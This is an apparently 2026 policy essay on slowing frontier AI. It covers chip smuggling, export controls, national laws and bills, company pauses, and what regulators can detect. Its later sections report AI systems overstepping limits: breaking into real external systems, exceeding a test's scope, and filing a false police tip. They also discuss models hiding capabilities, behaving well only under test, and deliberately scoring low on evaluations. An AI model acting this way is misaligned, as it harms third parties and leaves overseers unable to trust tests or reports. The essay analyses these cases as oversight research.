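Huang told the senators that Nvidia could do little about diversion because the leak was probably at its "customer's customer's customer". On 8 December the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed and others. The charges are unproven and do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

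American export controls bind the first seller of a chip firmly but have a weaker hold on each later buyer, and reselling the chips inside China is not a crime there. The United States therefore needs help from the countries the chips pass through. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether chips were re-exported, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

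The US government has also been slow to act. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed the following month and says it never received a formal warning. Tang reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, so diplomatic concerns can delay even a purely national control.

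The November 2026 rule requires additional licences for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters and data centres must also check whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It is too early to know how much smuggling this will prevent. The government can also loosen its controls at any time. In January 2026 it began allowing case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new policy could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so legal sales on that scale would exceed the median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

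### People who run downloaded weights

Customs officers cannot stop a file from crossing a border, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run them without producing a signal outsiders could observe, as Koonin points out. A government has its best chance of controlling a model before the weights are published, when it can still give orders to the developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release, according to Dodge and Hochberg. The department had no such power over Moonshot.

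The law can still bind some users after a model is published. The AI Act applies to organisations in the EU that use an AI system, but it exempts people who use one for personal, non-professional purposes, as White & Case explain. A hospital running a downloaded model may therefore have duties that a hobbyist does not.

The size of the model also matters. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running the model entirely on H100s would take at least seven. Most people would have to rent that equipment from a cloud company, which a regulator can find. A model with 70 billion weights needs only 35 gigabytes and fits on a single H100 or a powerful desktop computer.

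A treaty would not make these users easier to find. It could oblige its members to stop their developers from publishing dangerous models, but a single developer in a non-member state could still supply the whole world. This is a serious gap in any attempt to prevent misuse. It matters less for slowing frontier development, because turning downloaded weights into a much more capable model would usually still require a data centre, where a limit on large training runs would apply.

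### Would democracies obey while authoritarian states cheat?

Critics of arms control expect any AI treaty to bind the two sides unequally. In Koonin's view, compliance would be "genuine and observable" in democracies, which have open research and the rule of law, but "voluntary and unverifiable" in authoritarian states. Dodge and Hochberg go further and argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and would gain from slowing everybody else down, and because it intends to cheat. As precedents for cheating, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record in the Cold War.

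The claim about the rule of law is plausible. An American company that broke a training limit would have to worry about courts, journalists and its own employees, and a Chinese laboratory working for the state would have less to fear from them. The claim about China's intentions is weaker. A country that is behind has good reason to want a limit on the leader whether or not it plans to cheat, so China's interest in an agreement is weak evidence about its honesty.

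Supporters of arms control reply that verification exists because rivals do not trust each other. The Soviet record fits this reply fairly well. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after joining it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did have inspections, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile starting in 2008. Inspections may not fully explain the earlier compliance, since the Soviet leadership of 1987 also wanted better relations with the West.

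Better inspectors cannot make a treaty work if nobody responds to the breaches they find. Dodge and Hochberg write that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it.

Verification must be more reliable when a cheat has more to gain. Suppose a breach is detected with probability *q*, and the cheat gains *G* if the breach stays hidden and loses *L* if it is detected. Cheating is worthwhile on average when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*. If the gain and the loss are equal, a detection rate above 50 per cent is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, the rate must exceed 90 per cent. The objection is therefore strongest for superintelligence, where a hidden breach might bring a decisive advantage.

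Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible for AI, partly because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. This is a good argument against trying to verify how people use a model, but a weaker one against a limit on training, since inspectors could count chips and examine large data centres without knowing what every model was for.

Democracies don't always keep their agreements either. Koonin observes that countries signed climate accords and later withdrew, but Canada, which left the Kyoto Protocol, and the United States, which left the Paris Agreement, are democracies. The United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they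 would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, which had never joined the treaty.

These were open withdrawals, which, unlike secret violations, give the other side time to react. But democracies have also failed to meet their obligations under treaties they remained in. The United States missed its final 2012 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons and did not finish until 2023. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention also allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The record gives some support to the view that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat in secret. It also gives the Chinese government reason to doubt that the United States would honour a treaty after the president who approved it leaves office.

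An American limit adopted without a treaty would bind the two sides even more unequally. Dodge and Hochberg avoid this problem by opposing limits on American developers and proposing to deny chips to China instead. But they admit that governments do not police the supply of chips "with anything like the rigor needed to close the diversion routes". Even perfect enforcement would slow only China and leave the companies at the frontier free to go as fast as they can.

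## How far would national laws slow AI development?

None of the main national laws on AI limits how fast a developer may train more capable models. Some require developers to publish information, some require approval before a release, and some let the government order a developer to stop. Three proposals in the US Congress would go further than current US law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Only the SAFE AI draft would let a regulator limit the pace of development.

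| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure or outside tests | Approval before release | Power to halt | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | In force | Yes | No | Yes, in the EU market | No |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | Yes | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services | No |
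| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Requested | No | No | No |
| US export controls | In force | No | No | Yes, by barring foreign users | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Promised | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Yes, by government testers | Yes | Yes |

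### What disclosure laws can change

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That much computation would take 16,000 H100s about six months at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a typical rate for large training runs. These companies must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical transparency rules, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026). The New York legislature first passed a stronger version, which would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

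One provision of SB 53 could slow a developer down by requiring large companies to follow their own published frameworks. If a company writes that it will not train beyond a certain level until its security improves, California can penalise it for going ahead anyway. But the company decides what to promise, and it can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the provision covers. Some frameworks also promise very little. Bullock says xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with a "barebones framework" and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

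Illinois has passed a law, not yet in effect, that adds independent audits. The companies will pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects those auditors to compete by causing their customers the least trouble. He thinks a federal agency could prevent this with detailed rules and licences, but doubts that a state government has the staff to do so.

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is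 more, and can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A developer that withdrew a model from Europe would lose customers but could still train its next model. A voluntary code of practice under the Act comes closer to stopping training. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code slows a company no more than its own caution would.

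### Approval before release

Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the company cannot launch the service until the regulator has registered it. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The measures exempt research and internal use, so a company waiting for approval can keep training models on as many chips as it has.

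The United States has no formal approval rule, but the government has come close to one in practice. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Companies may refuse. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new model, Fable 5. Anthropic therefore had to withdraw the model from the public altogether, Bullock writes.

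According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently acted because another company had warned it about a loophole in the model's restrictions on finding software flaws. It acted before the testing process set out in the June order could have begun. Bullock calls the result a "de facto licensing regime", built on powers not designed for AI and with no due process for the company. The government can therefore stop a release very quickly under existing law, at least when it can point to foreign users. But the order did not bar Anthropic from further training, and the company released a stronger version, Fable 5.2, in November.

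### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement.

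The accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company that ignored it would break no law unless it had misled customers or investors about its compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. None of the four layers limits the pace of development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 55 per cent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

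Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

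In December, the task force and the companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. Each company has until 31 December to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. But the commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

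### Three bills before Congress

All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws, so California could still set stricter rules than Congress.

The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. That version would have required developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines the term to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which contains no binding federal safety standards. If an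 evaluator reported that a company's safeguards were weak, the company would therefore still not have to meet any federal minimum.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, which would delay customers' access but might barely slow development. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and each review takes one month. The public gets every model a month later, but the models still arrive six months apart because the developer can work on the next one during the review. Development slows only if the regulator refuses approval, or if the company needs the revenue or feedback from one release to build the next model.

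The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use. If a developer needs each new model to help build its successor, the month of waiting would lengthen the interval between generations from six months to seven, slowing development by about 14 per cent. The draft would also require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is the only one of the three with a current Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

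### How a regulator could limit growth

The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require developers to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. It is unclear from the quoted wording whether CAISI would set the bounds itself or approve bounds that developers proposed. How much a bound slowed development would also depend heavily on what it measured.

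Training compute is the easiest input to measure. Suppose a developer's largest training run could use at most twice as much compute as its largest run a year earlier. That is well below the four- to fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, but the limit would not cover improvements in training methods. If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, as it did for image recognition, better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.5 each year. Combined with fourfold growth in compute, this makes "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better methods) grow tenfold a year. The table shows what happens if the regulator limits only the compute.

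| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, without a limit | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Twofold | 5-fold | 17 months |
| None | 2.5-fold | 30 months |

If each tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same improvement, even a complete freeze on the size of training runs would leave development at 40 per cent of its former speed. The true figure could be lower if the limit also covered researchers' experiments, because they need compute to test new methods. But AI systems that do research could find better methods faster, which would raise the figure and make a limit on training compute alone less effective every year.

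A regulator could instead limit the share of a company's compute that is used to make models more capable. The AI Futures Project's proposal would cap this share at 5 per cent. For a company that now uses half its compute this way, that would be a tenfold cut. But if the company's total compute tripled every year, its compute for capabilities research would return to today's level after about 25 months and would keep tripling every year. To keep development slow, the regulator would have to keep lowering the share or limit the amount of compute used for this research.

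Developers could not use better methods to get around a direct limit on capabilities. The regulator could let a developer's score on an index like Epoch AI's rise by a fixed number of points a year. But nobody knows a model's exact score before training it, so the developer would have to test saved versions during the run and stop when one reached the limit. A developer close to its limit would also benefit from a low score, and could get one by training the model to fail certain questions or by testing it without useful tools. The regulator would need tests that the developer had never seen.

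A law limiting how much each new model can improve would also have to set a baseline for measuring the improvement. If the baseline were each company's own previous model, a company that was behind could never catch up while the leader used its full allowance. If it were the best model in the industry, other companies could catch up at any speed and only the leaders would have to wait. The second design restrains the frontier just as much and does less damage to competition.

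The SAFE AI draft would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would have to define "meaningful", since a person who approves every experiment has far more control than one who signs a monthly summary. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own. A regulator would need this data to enforce a limit on such automation.

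### An 18-month wait

Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of its rules would start in July 2028. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would rise about 32-fold in that time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might become fully able to improve itself in 2027, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). If Clark is right, the power to limit automated research could arrive a year or more too late.

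Delays of this length are common, because a new regulator has to hire staff, write standards and hear objections. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models 12 months to prepare and waited another 12 before enforcing the rules. Congress could set shorter deadlines, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did when it set 180-day deadlines for three sets of regulations. A long wait can also be counterproductive, because a company that expects a limit on growth has a reason to finish its largest training runs before the limit begins. A larger starting point allows larger runs later. Congress could remove that incentive by measuring growth from the day the bill became law.

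### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

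Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they evaluated could pay them. The draft would override state laws such as SB 53 and would never let the Commerce Department set safety standards, so stricter rules would require another act of Congress.

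Anthropic had good reason to want protection from arbitrary orders after the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 without a hearing. A court could provide that protection, but a full hearing beforehand would be too slow if a model were already out of control. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered a compromise by letting the Commerce Secretary act first and then giving the company an expedited hearing. Hashim grants that Anthropic's draft improves on that bill in some respects, including company security and the risks of automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it will revise it. As leaked, the draft would probably slow development less than any of the three bills in Congress.

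### What a halt involves

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026. It announced the first pause on 18 August, according to Axios, and stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. The pause did not cover the company's other training.

The second pause was broader. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's ordinary business continued. On 29 September, its president signed the White House accord and it reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

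A pause like this delays a developer but loses little of its earlier work, because developers save copies of a model's weights during training and can resume from the latest one. Eleven days is about 5 per cent of a seven-month lead. OpenAI tightened its controls after the pause. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

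A government could impose a much longer halt. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days and then for another 90, about four and a half months in total, with renewals only on fresh evidence of imminent catastrophic risk. But an order against one company's model would not stop its competitors. If they were a few weeks behind, the order would delay the frontier by only those few weeks. Slowing the whole frontier would take an order that covered every leading developer at once.

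OpenAI also decided what to stop and when to resume, and the public knows the scope of both pauses mainly from the company's account. A regulator that ordered a halt would need independent evidence that the training had stopped.

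## What can a national regulator find out?

Most of the evidence about a training run is on the developer's computers. Job schedulers log which chips ran and for how long, storage systems hold saved copies of the weights, and employees discuss the results in writing. A government can order a company on its territory to hand over these records, and can prosecute managers who lie about them. A foreign inspector sees only what the host government has agreed to show. The table lists six powers that a state could use on its own developers.

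| Power | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to produce documents | Size, length and purpose of a run | Which teams use a model, and for what | Test results from before the release |
| Entry to premises | Number of chips, original logs | Who has access, which safeguards are on | Little |
| Resident evaluators | New runs, within days | Changes in daily use | Whether the company skipped its own checks |
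| Protected whistleblowers | Runs missing from the official records | Ignored warnings, hidden incidents | Pressure to release early |
| Cloud providers' records | Chips rented, hours and payments | Amount of use, but not its purpose | Growth in customer demand |
| Penalties for false statements | More reliable compute figures | More reliable answers about use | More reliable safety claims |

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a provider and examine the model itself, including its source code if necessary. It can fine a provider as much for a false or misleading answer as for breaching the Act's safety duties. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material carries up to five years in prison. American inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner refuses them entry, but the courts let Congress authorize inspections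 without one in closely regulated industries such as mining. Unannounced inspections can stop a company from deleting logs, but they add little when counting chips, since nobody can move 100,000 of them overnight.

Resident evaluators work inside the company all the time. American regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants and examiners at the largest banks, and Amodei cites the bank examiners as a precedent for putting outsiders inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October 2026 his company began to honour its promise of employee-like access by admitting a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have workspace, company equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive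 findings. Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023.

Whistleblowers can reveal what official records leave out. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework of the same title, Khan (2026) considers protecting them one of the easiest measures to pass, because Congress can copy California's SB 53 and existing laws on financial fraud. But protection for reporting "severe risks" is hard to enforce if the law never defines them. An employee who reported an unapproved run above a compute threshold would have a stronger claim to protection, because the size of a run can be calculated.

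### An unreported training run

Suppose a law requires approval for every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. (An executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report runs of that size, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) A company rents 100,000 H100s from a cloud provider and starts a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without telling the regulator. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the run crosses the threshold on day 29 and finishes on day 87.

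1. Before the run, the company signs a contract for the chips. At $2 per chip per hour, it will pay $4.8 million a day. The contract gives the amount of compute but not its purpose, since the company might want the chips for serving customers.
2. On day 1, the scheduler logs a single job on all 100,000 chips. Serving customers involves many smaller, separate jobs, so this entry is strong evidence of training. A resident evaluator with access to the scheduler could see it the same day.
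3. By day 29, the engineers who keep the run going know that it has crossed the threshold. Any of them could tell the regulator.
4. On day 30, the cloud provider compiles a monthly report, if the law requires one. It lists 72 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the regulator asks the company what it was doing.
5. The company replies that it was serving customers. The regulator orders it to produce the scheduler logs and asks the cloud provider how much data left the building. In a training run, data moves mostly between the chips, while a service sends its answers out to customers.
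6. If these inquiries take two weeks, the regulator can halt the run about halfway through. The company's false reply is a separate offence.

A company that owned its data centre would be harder to catch, because no cloud provider could report it. Electricity bills would not help much. The chips and their cooling might draw 140 megawatts, but a busy data centre uses a lot of power whatever it is computing. Without a resident evaluator or a whistleblower, the regulator might have to wait for a yearly audit, or for the company to release a suspiciously good model, which would not happen if the company used the model only for its own research.

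The company could also split the work into four runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each starting from the weights that the last one produced, and argue that none of them crossed the threshold. The law can prevent this by counting all the compute that went into a set of weights. If the company rented from several cloud providers, the regulator would have to add up their reports to catch it. Falsifying the logs is riskier, because the scheduler, storage and billing records would all have to match, and more employees would have to keep quiet.

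### When the company itself doesn't know

Somebody at a company always knows about a three-month training run, but nobody may know what a model does once it is running. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the police system's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the incident. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it happened, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

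A duty to report incidents would not have helped. Under California's SB 53, the usual 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that is slow to search its records does not miss the deadline. A false tip that injured nobody would also fall well short of the law's definition of a critical incident. Broadening that definition is not simple. Khan points out that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

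Outside scrutiny can lead a company to search its own records more carefully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real external systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. The company found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January 2026, until August, when staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside research group.

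Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first automated stage flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other case of similar severity. Reading the flagged transcripts by hand would take METR's six embedded employees about 3,200 working days, or roughly 13 years, if each read one a minute for eight hours a day. A regulator will therefore have to use AI for this work, preferably a model other than the one under investigation.

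A regulator may also have clear facts and still be unsure how to interpret them. Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and in its own assessment it judged the behaviour misaligned. Penalties for false statements would be of little use here, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the company did not believe its first interpretation.

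### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. The argument rests partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

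Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's first assessment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

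Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples it had withheld from the public version.

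Limited capabilities stop being a reason for confidence as models improve. Anthropic concedes in its report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and may recognise tests more often. A model that hides its abilities, or behaves well only because it recognises a test, can produce the same test results as a safe one. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A regulator who read every document Anthropic has could therefore still be unable to tell whether a model might try to escape human control.

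METR had much deeper access for two November assessments of automated AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator enforcing a limit on capabilities would face the same difficulty, even with full access.

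Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the second assessment, saying that this evidence could help other developers. This is a bigger problem for the public than for a national regulator, which can read trade secrets under a duty of confidentiality. Khan suggests that companies file unredacted safety reports with the regulator, so that somebody can check whether the published versions are complete.

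### What tests can miss

A regulator can also test a model directly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 and found that it went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

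Misbehaviour is easy to catch in testing when it is common. If a model misbehaved in only one run out of 100, however, testers would have about a 65 per cent chance (0.99⁴³) of seeing no cases in 43 runs. At one run in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A model that misbehaved at that rate while handling a million tasks a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

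These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. University researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI regulator would likewise need records of ordinary use to compare with its test results.

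Another weakness of capability tests is that failure doesn't prove a model can't do a task, because the testers may have used poor instructions or the model may have held back. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged Mythos 5 likely unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, drawing partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, and based its assessment mainly on background trends and what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

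A regulator can therefore enforce a compute threshold much more confidently than a capability threshold.

### Dependence on the companies

In all these cases, the company being evaluated provided the evaluators' access and much of their evidence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Some of METR's employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants.

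Critics are right about METR's limited authority, and only a law could fix that. The evidence that METR's ties have softened its judgements is weaker. Its October review was critical, and before that, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. But Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and the public might never have heard of it.

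Closeness to the company can also help an auditor. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), evaluators questioned Anthropic employees in writing and in interviews. They asked follow-up questions that an auditor less familiar with the company might not have asked, and these helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

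A government agency would have legal authority but would still depend on the industry for expertise. Khan expects CAISI to need people who have worked at frontier developers, because few others have the skills. He recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods for them. The American aviation regulator had the same problem and delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people.

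Khan nevertheless makes a good case for government testing. Private auditors are useful when there are too many companies for an agency to assess, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers would not depend on fees from those companies, and they could work more closely with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. The Great American AI Act implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, or $20 million for each developer. Khan thinks the main constraint would be competing with the companies' salaries rather than paying for compute.

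An understaffed agency is a bigger problem if the law lets companies release their models when the agency misses a deadline. OpenAI's framework would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. If CAISI ran out of time, though, a developer could release its model without penalty, so the check would be weakest when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead.

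Independent auditors could relieve some of the pressure, but Khan doubts that enough qualified ones exist yet. Auditors would have less incentive to please the companies that pay them if someone else selected them and they were replaced regularly.

Liability depends less on the regulator's skill. A company that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to look for problems itself, and people who sue it can obtain internal documents through the courts. Lawsuits against American tobacco companies in the 1990s uncovered millions of pages of such documents, but only after decades of harm. Khan observes that liability cannot undo a catastrophe. It could even discourage a company from investigating its own models, since a written record of a problem could later be used as evidence against it. A law that relied on liability would therefore also need to require companies to keep and search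 their logs.

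## What would a treaty say, and how near are governments to one?

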